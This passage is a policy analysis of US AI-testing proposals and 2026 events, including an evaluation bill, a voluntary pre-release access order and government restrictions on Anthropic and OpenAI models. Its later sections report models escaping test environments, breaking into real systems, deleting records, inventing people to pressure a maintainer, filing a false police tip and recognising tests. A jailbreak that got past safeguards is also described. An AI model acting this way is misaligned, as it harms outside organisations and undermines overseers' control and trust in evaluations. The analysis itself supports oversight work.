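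When the senators introduced the bill, the White House was warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). Because the bill sets no pass mark, the main burdens on developers would be the work, the delay and the risk to their trade secrets. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in a statement from the group that Congress should take oversight seriously if companies are right that AI could surpass human intelligence. His argument supports doing more than this bill does, because a report that a developer may ignore would be weak protection against such a system.

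### What Congress would receive

One of the bill's stated purposes is to give Congress the evidence it needs to regulate AI. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, and then update it at least once a year. If the department took the full 90 days to set up the programme, the first plan would be based on at most 270 days of testing.

The plan would summarise the test results and recommend standards, certification and licensing rules. It would propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically, and advise on whether the work needed more money or a new agency. It would also assess whether models were approaching "artificial superintelligence", the bill's term for AI that can work independently for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human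 control.

If superintelligence seemed likely, the programme would have to propose ways to prevent or manage its development, including "potential nationalization". The department would only propose these options, and the bill would not let it take over a company.

The report on each model would go to the developer, but not automatically to Congress. If the department tested a model a month after an annual update, the public could be using it for most of a year before Congress read a summary of the results. The bill does not require the department to warn Congress sooner, even about an urgent danger. GAO could probably request individual reports, but it would be simpler for the department to send them to the relevant committees as soon as they were finished.

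Congress would directly control one part of the programme, the definition of the models it covers. The secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution goes through the same steps as a bill, so it avoids the constitutional problem in *INS v. Chadha*.

The arrangement would stop the department from extending its own authority to small companies. But if Congress did nothing, the old definition would stay in force even if it became outdated. Under a "report and wait" rule, a new definition would instead take effect unless Congress blocked it.

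### Anthropic's evidence against the compute threshold

The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order. Evidence published in December 2026 suggests this threshold would miss many of the most capable models.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discussed how to measure AI progress in order to control its speed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that some of these set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That total already includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, so the department could not bring these models under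 the bill by counting all the stages.

The threshold might have covered the models that worried the government most. In a reply to that post, another user points out that "most" does not rule out Mythos and Fable having used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Anthropic has apparently not published a figure for each model, so outsiders cannot tell. If Mythos exceeded the threshold, Anthropic would have had to take part in the programme, but the ban would still not have applied to its smaller models.

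The senators could have foreseen this problem. In the note that Willison published six months before they introduced the bill, Anthropic also said that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10<sup>26</sup> model, although it expected future models to be much bigger.

Developers can improve a model without much more computation by finding better algorithms. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet did almost equally well at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text, but scored 137 on the same index, against 149 for o3. The scores are only roughly comparable because the tests used different settings.

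A fixed threshold can quickly become outdated. If better methods cut the computation needed for a particular ability by two thirds each year, a model that needed 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations when the law passed could be matched a year later by one that needed only 10<sup>26</sup>, which would fall outside the law. After three years, an equally capable model would need about 10<sup>25</sup>, with four years of the programme still to run.

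However, the largest models may start growing again. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 used less computation in its first stage of training than its predecessor, according to the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> operations to continue its earlier trend. Transformer attributes the change partly to a shortage of chips, and Epoch's researchers expected growth to resume with GPT-6. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations might then cover more new models, but smaller ones could still become dangerous.

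Congress could lower the threshold, but that would bring in more companies. Anthropic's draft bill set it at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objected in October 2026 that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on November 30 he put the computation used for leading models at roughly 10<sup>27</sup> operations, about 100 times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's figures, published four days later, suggest that 10<sup>25</sup> is much closer to the frontier than Sacks said, at least for Anthropic. His concern about smaller companies still holds, because more of them will be able to afford 10<sup>25</sup> operations as computing gets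 cheaper.

A law could define the models it covers by what they can do. An earlier bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act* (ETO AGORA), defined a "foundation model" partly by its high performance at tasks that pose a serious security risk. The definition also required at least tens of billions of parameters, which might exclude smaller but capable models. Any definition based on ability has a drawback, because someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it.

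Congress could reduce that problem by using more than one trigger. The law could keep computation as the first filter and also cover any model that performs as well as one already in the programme on a short set of standard questions. That would bring in efficient models without making every startup go through a full evaluation.

### The choice of the Energy Department

The Department of Energy is a reasonable choice for testing the most sensitive dangers. It runs 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design nuclear weapons. They have secure buildings, supercomputers and staff cleared to handle classified information. The department's experts could judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon was correct, but private testers would struggle to because they are not usually allowed to see secret weapons designs.

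They would be less able to judge threats to civil liberties or jobs. The department might also duplicate some of CAISI's work, although the two agencies could avoid this by sharing their tests.

A more serious problem is that the bill provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News notes. The department would have to pay for expert red teams and secure testing out of its existing budget, or wait for Congress to give it more. An underfunded programme could produce superficial tests or long queues, and developers would still have to take part.

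The programme could also attract spies. If the department collected the weights and training data of every leading American model, one theft could do enormous damage. The weapons laboratories have long experience guarding secrets, but the bill has no rules on how to store these materials or when to delete them. The department could reduce the risk by testing models on the developers' own computers whenever it did not need a copy.

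### Licensing, compulsory tests and voluntary standards

Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed a stronger system in September 2023. Under their one-page framework, an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for risky uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. The senators also wanted people to be able to sue companies whose AI harmed them.

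The 2025 bill postpones the decision about licensing until the government has collected evidence from its tests. That may be easier to defend than writing licensing rules before anyone knows what a reliable test looks like. But in the meantime, the public would have no protection from a developer that took the tests and ignored the results.

Two other bills would help the government learn to test AI without requiring developers to take part. The TEST AI Act, led by Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, would have NIST work with the Energy Department and other agencies on testbeds, shared facilities for trying out AI systems. The Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952 in its 2026 version) would write CAISI into law and support testbeds and voluntary standards. Both could make later mandatory tests more reliable, but under either bill a company with a dangerous model could decline to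 cooperate.

| Proposal | Who would test | Must developers take part? | Could a bad result stop a release? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework | Developers, with audits by a licensing body | Yes | Yes, if the body refused a licence | An outline, not a bill |
| S. 2938 | The Energy Department | Yes, above the compute threshold | No | Not law |
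| TEST AI Act | NIST, the Energy Department and other agencies | No | No | Not law |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | CAISI and its partners | No | No | Not law |

S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* listed no further action in June 2026. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, prefers lighter regulation and introduced a bill in September 2025 to let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. The committee approved earlier versions of the TEST AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act in July 2024, but neither became law. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any of the three current bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027.

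## The voluntary 30-day access scheme of 2026

While S. 2938 was still in committee, the Trump administration created a testing scheme that needed no vote in Congress. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, but within a month, before the scheme was ready, the administration had ordered Anthropic to restrict two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold one back.

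### What the order covers

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design the scheme. It required them to consult several White House officials and NIST, the parent body of CAISI.

The agencies first had to develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

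This definition avoids one weakness of S. 2938 because it can cover a model trained with relatively little computation if the model is good enough at hacking. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify if it was mediocre at hacking. Outsiders also can't judge whether the threshold is sensible because the tests are secret.

A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give agencies access under agreed protections for its trade secrets, and work with them to choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. Much of the order concerns defending computer networks, and it suggests giving covered models to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities where appropriate. It also created a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The White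 House announced its launch in July, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

The order does not specify how deep the government's access should be, and it does not mention model weights or versions of a model without safeguards. It also does not require agencies to finish a test, give the developer a report or tell Congress what they found.

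### When the 30 days end

Accounts differ on which release the 30-day period precedes. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) describes access before developers release models "more broadly". *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) refers to public release. Insurance Journal reports that the period comes before models go to any organisation outside the government, while the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, reports that it comes before trusted partners receive them.

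The text supports the earlier date, because it gives agencies access for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners".

OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners on June 26 and to the public on July 9. A 30-day review ending with the partner release would have begun on May 27. A review ending with the public release would have begun on June 9, and the partners would have been using the models for almost two weeks before it finished.

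Thirty days is also a maximum. A developer that gave the government two days would still be within the terms of the order.

### The clause against licensing

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Officials had also fought for weeks over how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*.

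Under the final order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. An agency that finds something alarming during the 30 days therefore cannot use the scheme to stop the release.

The clause limits only what agencies may do under that section. Another part of the order preserves the powers departments already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

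### The directive of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both used one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to some Project Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the company received a government directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The directive gave no details of the security concern behind it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

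Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the government had been worried because researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it was right to compare against older models. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities in the Amazon report as "by all accounts" not cutting-edge. The government may have feared that more serious jailbreaks would soon follow, which would be a better reason to act than the flaws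 themselves.

Earlier access would not necessarily have prevented the episode. According to Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Together with the company's own teams, they spent thousands of hours on the work. None had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But after release, the public can soon do more testing than any group of experts. If a model has 200 million users and one in 10,000 spends an hour trying to defeat its safeguards, they will do 20,000 hours of testing.

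The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that Commerce most likely used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the department privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but barring every foreign national from a commercial product was unprecedented.

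Export law is also a clumsy way to deal with a weak safeguard. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost access.

### How Anthropic got its models back

After two weeks of negotiations, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 26 that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, so a small group of organisations regained access to Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, before the public regained access to Fable 5. This order makes sense if the main worry was who would use the models.

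The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and said it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the government's own testers thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to understand why Commerce had to act so suddenly.

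Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although the June 2 order did not require approval for any model.

Anthropic then proposed a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It would score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
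- how easily someone could discover it

The Amazon technique would score low on the first of these, since older models could do the same work. An agreed scale would have given Commerce and Anthropic something specific to argue about in June, though it would not end disputes about scores.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 during these negotiations. The White House's cyber and science offices asked the company to release it first to a small group of partners. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A person familiar with the matter attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick, who spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that week, wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

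OpenAI agreed, and began a limited preview on June 26. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over who took part. Axios and Wingrove and Metz say the government approved the partners, while OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was participating. OpenAI objected to making such a process the "long-term default", arguing that it would keep the best tools from users and developers.

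The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for general release on July 7, after technical tests and discussions with OpenAI executives, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). OpenAI released the model two days later.

| Model | When the government intervened | What it did | When wider access began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Three days after release to selected partners | Barred foreign nationals | June 26, for some US organisations |
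| Fable 5 | Three days after public release | Barred foreign nationals | July 1, for the public |
| GPT-5.6 | Before release | Asked OpenAI to begin with a small group | July 9, for the public |

The OpenAI case is closer to what supporters of early testing want, because officials raised concerns before the public had the model. It also shows how much influence the government can have without formal power to block a release. Axios described the two sides as negotiating access "case-by-case, in real time".

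### Four members of Congress ask for the evidence

In June, two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu of California, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida, wrote to Lutnick to ask what standard Commerce had applied to Anthropic. They asked about the department's legal authority, its technical evaluations, how it had reviewed the models, what Anthropic would have to do to restore access, and whether other companies' models could face the same treatment, according to Liccardo's office in *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*.

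In their letter, they warned that the decision could set a precedent for the whole industry and asked for the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind it, but they did not take Anthropic's side.

These questions show how little Congress knew about the government's decision to restrict a leading model. Obernolte had to ask how it was made, even though he and Lori Trahan had just published a draft law on federal oversight of AI. The most detailed public account of the evidence came from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from making that evidence look weak.

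The lawmakers asked for a reply by June 26, the day Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about Mythos 5. They could not compel one. A committee could have subpoenaed the department's records, but that would probably have taken longer than the restrictions lasted.

### The framework that the White House kept private

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline, according to Semafor, and officials presented it to companies at the White House on August 4. The officials did not plan to publish it, so most public information about it comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

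Axios's sources said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, so the scheme may now be broader than the order, which focused on hacking. Officials from several agencies would conduct the reviews. Developers are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready for release, so the government would test something close to the version customers will use. However, developers would have less time to fix any problems the tests find.

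During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited" in their access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the scheme would restrict internal deployment, which many earlier proposals did not address, but only for the last few weeks before release, when employees may already have used the model for months.

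The framework's most serious gap is that it leaves out open-weight models, which developers can't recall once released. It could have covered American open-weight models, though a voluntary American scheme could not have made Chinese developers submit theirs. Some developers of open models did not welcome the exemption. They told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval.

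Semafor pointed out that a company that had not seen the framework would find it hard to decide whether to join. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, wrote that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Some secrecy about the exact hacking tests is justified, but that does not explain why the government could not publish the length of the review, the agencies involved or a way to appeal.

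### Commerce or the intelligence agencies

The administration had been arguing since spring about who should examine the models. Hatheway cites a New York Times report from May that one option was to put the NSA, the White House cyber office and the director of national intelligence in charge. CAISI, the Commerce Department centre, already had agreements with the main developers and had tested their models.

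The June order favoured the security agencies. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered, while the Commerce Department is only one of the bodies the scheme's designers had to consult. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The lack of a check matters more because the tests are classified and the NSA does not publish its reasoning.

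In practice, Commerce had the most visible role in June. It issued the directive, negotiated with Anthropic and lifted the restrictions, and CAISI tested the new safeguards. But two White House offices made the request to OpenAI, so a developer that satisfied one part of the government could not be sure another would agree.

The NSA is well placed to judge hacking abilities because it employs some of the government's best hackers and can compare a model with secret tools. A civilian agency is better placed to explain its decisions, publish its methods and consider harms unrelated to espionage or war. Trahan, whose FRONTIER Act would give the job to a civilian agency, told Fortune that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". The NSA could run classified hacking tests, and Commerce could decide how to respond to the results.

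### The arguments for and against voluntary access

The strongest argument for the scheme is its speed. The administration designed it in two months, by which time S. 2938 had spent ten months in committee. Officials can also raise or lower the threshold as models improve, without waiting for Congress to amend a law.

Cooperation can also give testers help that would be difficult to compel. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but testers will learn more if the engineers who built it are willing to help. On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work with government evaluators, provide computing power for their tests and share new safeguards for the evaluators to try to break.

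It is unclear how willing the companies were. The source who spoke to Axios said OpenAI had been working with the administration since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of the same treatment does not fully explain its cooperation. But every developer at the August meeting knew what had happened to Fable 5.

Industry and its allies complain mainly about this uncertainty. Anthropic said that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a law with clear and fair procedures. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Fortune that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, criticised "ad hoc, transactional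 policymaking". He considered the Biden administration's proposals overly complex but at least predictable. Just Security reported speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Nobody has shown that this was the motive, but the suspicion was hard to dispel because the government kept its reasons secret.

Safety groups and some lawmakers complain instead that the scheme is too weak. California Insider quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who thinks companies will cut corners and can't be trusted to protect the public voluntarily. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Hatheway worries about independence, arguing that intelligence officials who work closely with the companies would be no better than the executives who now decide what is safe. She wants a network of university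 and nonprofit laboratories, with their own computers and funding, to test models before and after release and publish the results.

The scheme is weak when a developer declines to take part and arbitrary when officials use other powers to get what they want, so both criticisms can be correct. Publishing the criteria and creating an appeals process would make it less arbitrary without making it mandatory. But only a binding rule could address a developer's refusal to submit a dangerous model.

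### Outside auditors by December 31

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord that relies on private auditors to provide some of the missing independence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of control:

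1. technical controls that monitor models during training and deployment
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the company's board

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It created no legal duties.

In October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to advise on how the government should handle AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, which gives the intelligence side of the administration another important role. The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael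 of the Defense Department, is building a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force met the companies. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

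Under the accord, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, which is different from testing a model before release. The auditor could do this without examining the company's next model. A thorough audit could still be valuable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that independent experts should use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims, as auditors do in other industries, and publish conclusions that outsiders can trust. The accord does not choose a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both announce a successful audit after very different examinations.

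Auditors also need money and access, and the companies control both. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that it was still unclear in October who would pay the evaluators and how much access they would have. That month OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to tell an auditor about a problem.

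Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the task force, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government checks that the companies comply. "We're not just going to sit around and wait," he said in an October interview described in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The published commitments neither give the government a right to see the audits nor mention reports to Congress.

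## When harm came during testing

In 2026, models from three American developers broke into real organisations' computer systems during testing. One was a research prototype that nobody planned to release. Most proposals for early testing, however, assume that a model becomes dangerous when its developer releases it.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to see the most they could do, and had cut the test environment off from the open internet. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had escaped that environment and, while looking for the answers to the test, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

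The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems and got into four accounts on other online services. OpenAI says its customers' data was safe.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert only on July 19, about a week after the break-in, and the company connected the alert to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that there had been much earlier signs. Models had first reached the internet from inside the company on May 26, and an internal team noticed some of this activity at the time. The leaders who dealt with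 a related outage in early July did not know how serious it was.

The research prototype did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which became available to the public on July 9, played a smaller part. OpenAI blames the behaviour partly on very hard tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the models mentioned in messages to one another were among those 198. The models tried riskier and riskier methods instead of giving up. Many already had the answers but misjudged how the scoring worked, so the break-in did not improve their results.

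OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The company had tools that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not used them in these tests. It calculated that its newer monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

### Anthropic's accidental internet connections

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Within two days it found three incidents, which it made public on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, in records that the first search had missed. In all four, an outside company called Irregular had built a simulated network for the model to attack. Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection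 open.

| Model | Effect on real organisations | What the model did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Not yet studied in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took data from a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put malicious software online, where 15 systems ran it, and entered a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
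| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Eventually stopped |

The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, so it went unnoticed for about seven months. The earliest of the other three happened in April. The first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty set-up, because the models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It changed its explanation in September, after finding that the models tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still went ahead. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A member of Congress who had relied on the first explanation might have thought that fixing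 the connection would solve the problem.

On October 9 Anthropic disclosed some less serious cases. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which the police website marked as spam. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, a delay the department called "unacceptable". In another case, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, an unreleased model submitted a real government form. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but cut off internet access for all its internal tests. The leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force then said that companies' duty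 to report and fix such incidents was "not optional".

Other developers had similar accidents. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a real website during another misconfigured test involving Irregular, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Meta disclosed that a testing error had connected one of its models to the internet, and that the model had then exploited a weakness at another company.

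### The British institute's test

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also had an incident between July 25 and 28, while testing seven models on simulated networks. It had given the models internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

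In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, up to three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within about an hour.

The institute concluded that it should have reconsidered open internet access sooner as models improved. Its staff must now justify such access each time, and it is introducing live monitoring. Some of its instructions had also wrongly implied that the task was impossible without going outside the test. This only partly explains the behaviour, because a model sometimes broke the limits even when it had everything it needed.

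Strictly speaking, this test came after deployment. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to selected partners in June, though in a different form from the one the institute tested.

### A check at release can come too late

The Hugging Face incident shows that a model can do harm before deployment. A law that only stopped companies from releasing untested models would not have covered OpenAI's research prototype, and neither would the administration's voluntary 30-day scheme. Some bills from late 2026 therefore apply to models that companies use internally.

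The harm came from the tests themselves, so testing earlier would not have been enough. Removing safeguards and setting very hard tasks makes a test more informative but more dangerous. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the organisations' shared failure was not watching the models: "You just don't test without monitoring." The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

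Testers who contain a model by cutting off its internet access cannot see everything that an attacker could do with it. Containment also takes money and skill that a small tester may lack. A law that required more organisations to test models would put versions without safeguards in more places, so it would need to set security standards for testers as well as duties for developers.

Opponents of compulsory testing can point to the same events. The known harm was limited, and the companies and the institute disclosed it and made corrections without waiting for a law. For example, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system Anthropic built that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person. ICLE's case for waiting relies on small failures like these to teach people what to fix. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks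 talk of models "going rogue" hides the decisions of the people who set up the tests. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. Martin is wary of rushing to legislate after each incident and thinks better monitoring and clearer liability might deal with the immediate failures.

The harm stayed small partly through luck. UK AISI says several cases narrowly avoided greater harm, and that this depended on people being alert. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack, but it continued in most reruns. Anthropic searched for incidents only because OpenAI had published one. If OpenAI had kept quiet, everyone's corrections could have been delayed.

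The corrections are also incomplete. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that developers have enormous financial incentives to prevent this behaviour "and they still can't do it".

### How far to trust a clean result

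Anthropic says its checks before release did not reveal misconduct this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world. Testers can miss a behaviour if none of their tasks gives the model a reason to show it.

Testers can also stop too soon. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the models that carried out the Hugging Face break-in were using an unusually large amount of reasoning. A tester who ended each run after an hour might have seen nothing wrong.

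The number of runs also matters. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the British test's limits in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. At that rate, three runs of the same test would have about a 49% chance of showing no misconduct, and ten runs would have about a 10% chance. These figures are approximate because the calculation requires independent runs, and some models found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

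Testing is also difficult because models sometimes detect that they are being tested. In October 2025 Anthropic chose not to report the full results of one set of tests on Haiku 4.5. According to a passage that Willison quotes, the model's responses had often mentioned that it was in a test, so the company did not trust its behaviour to be representative. Nine months later the same model sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

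The problem has continued with newer models. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the British incident in a simulation. They left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often. They also suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Claude models partly because its reasoning more often mentioned a possible safety test.

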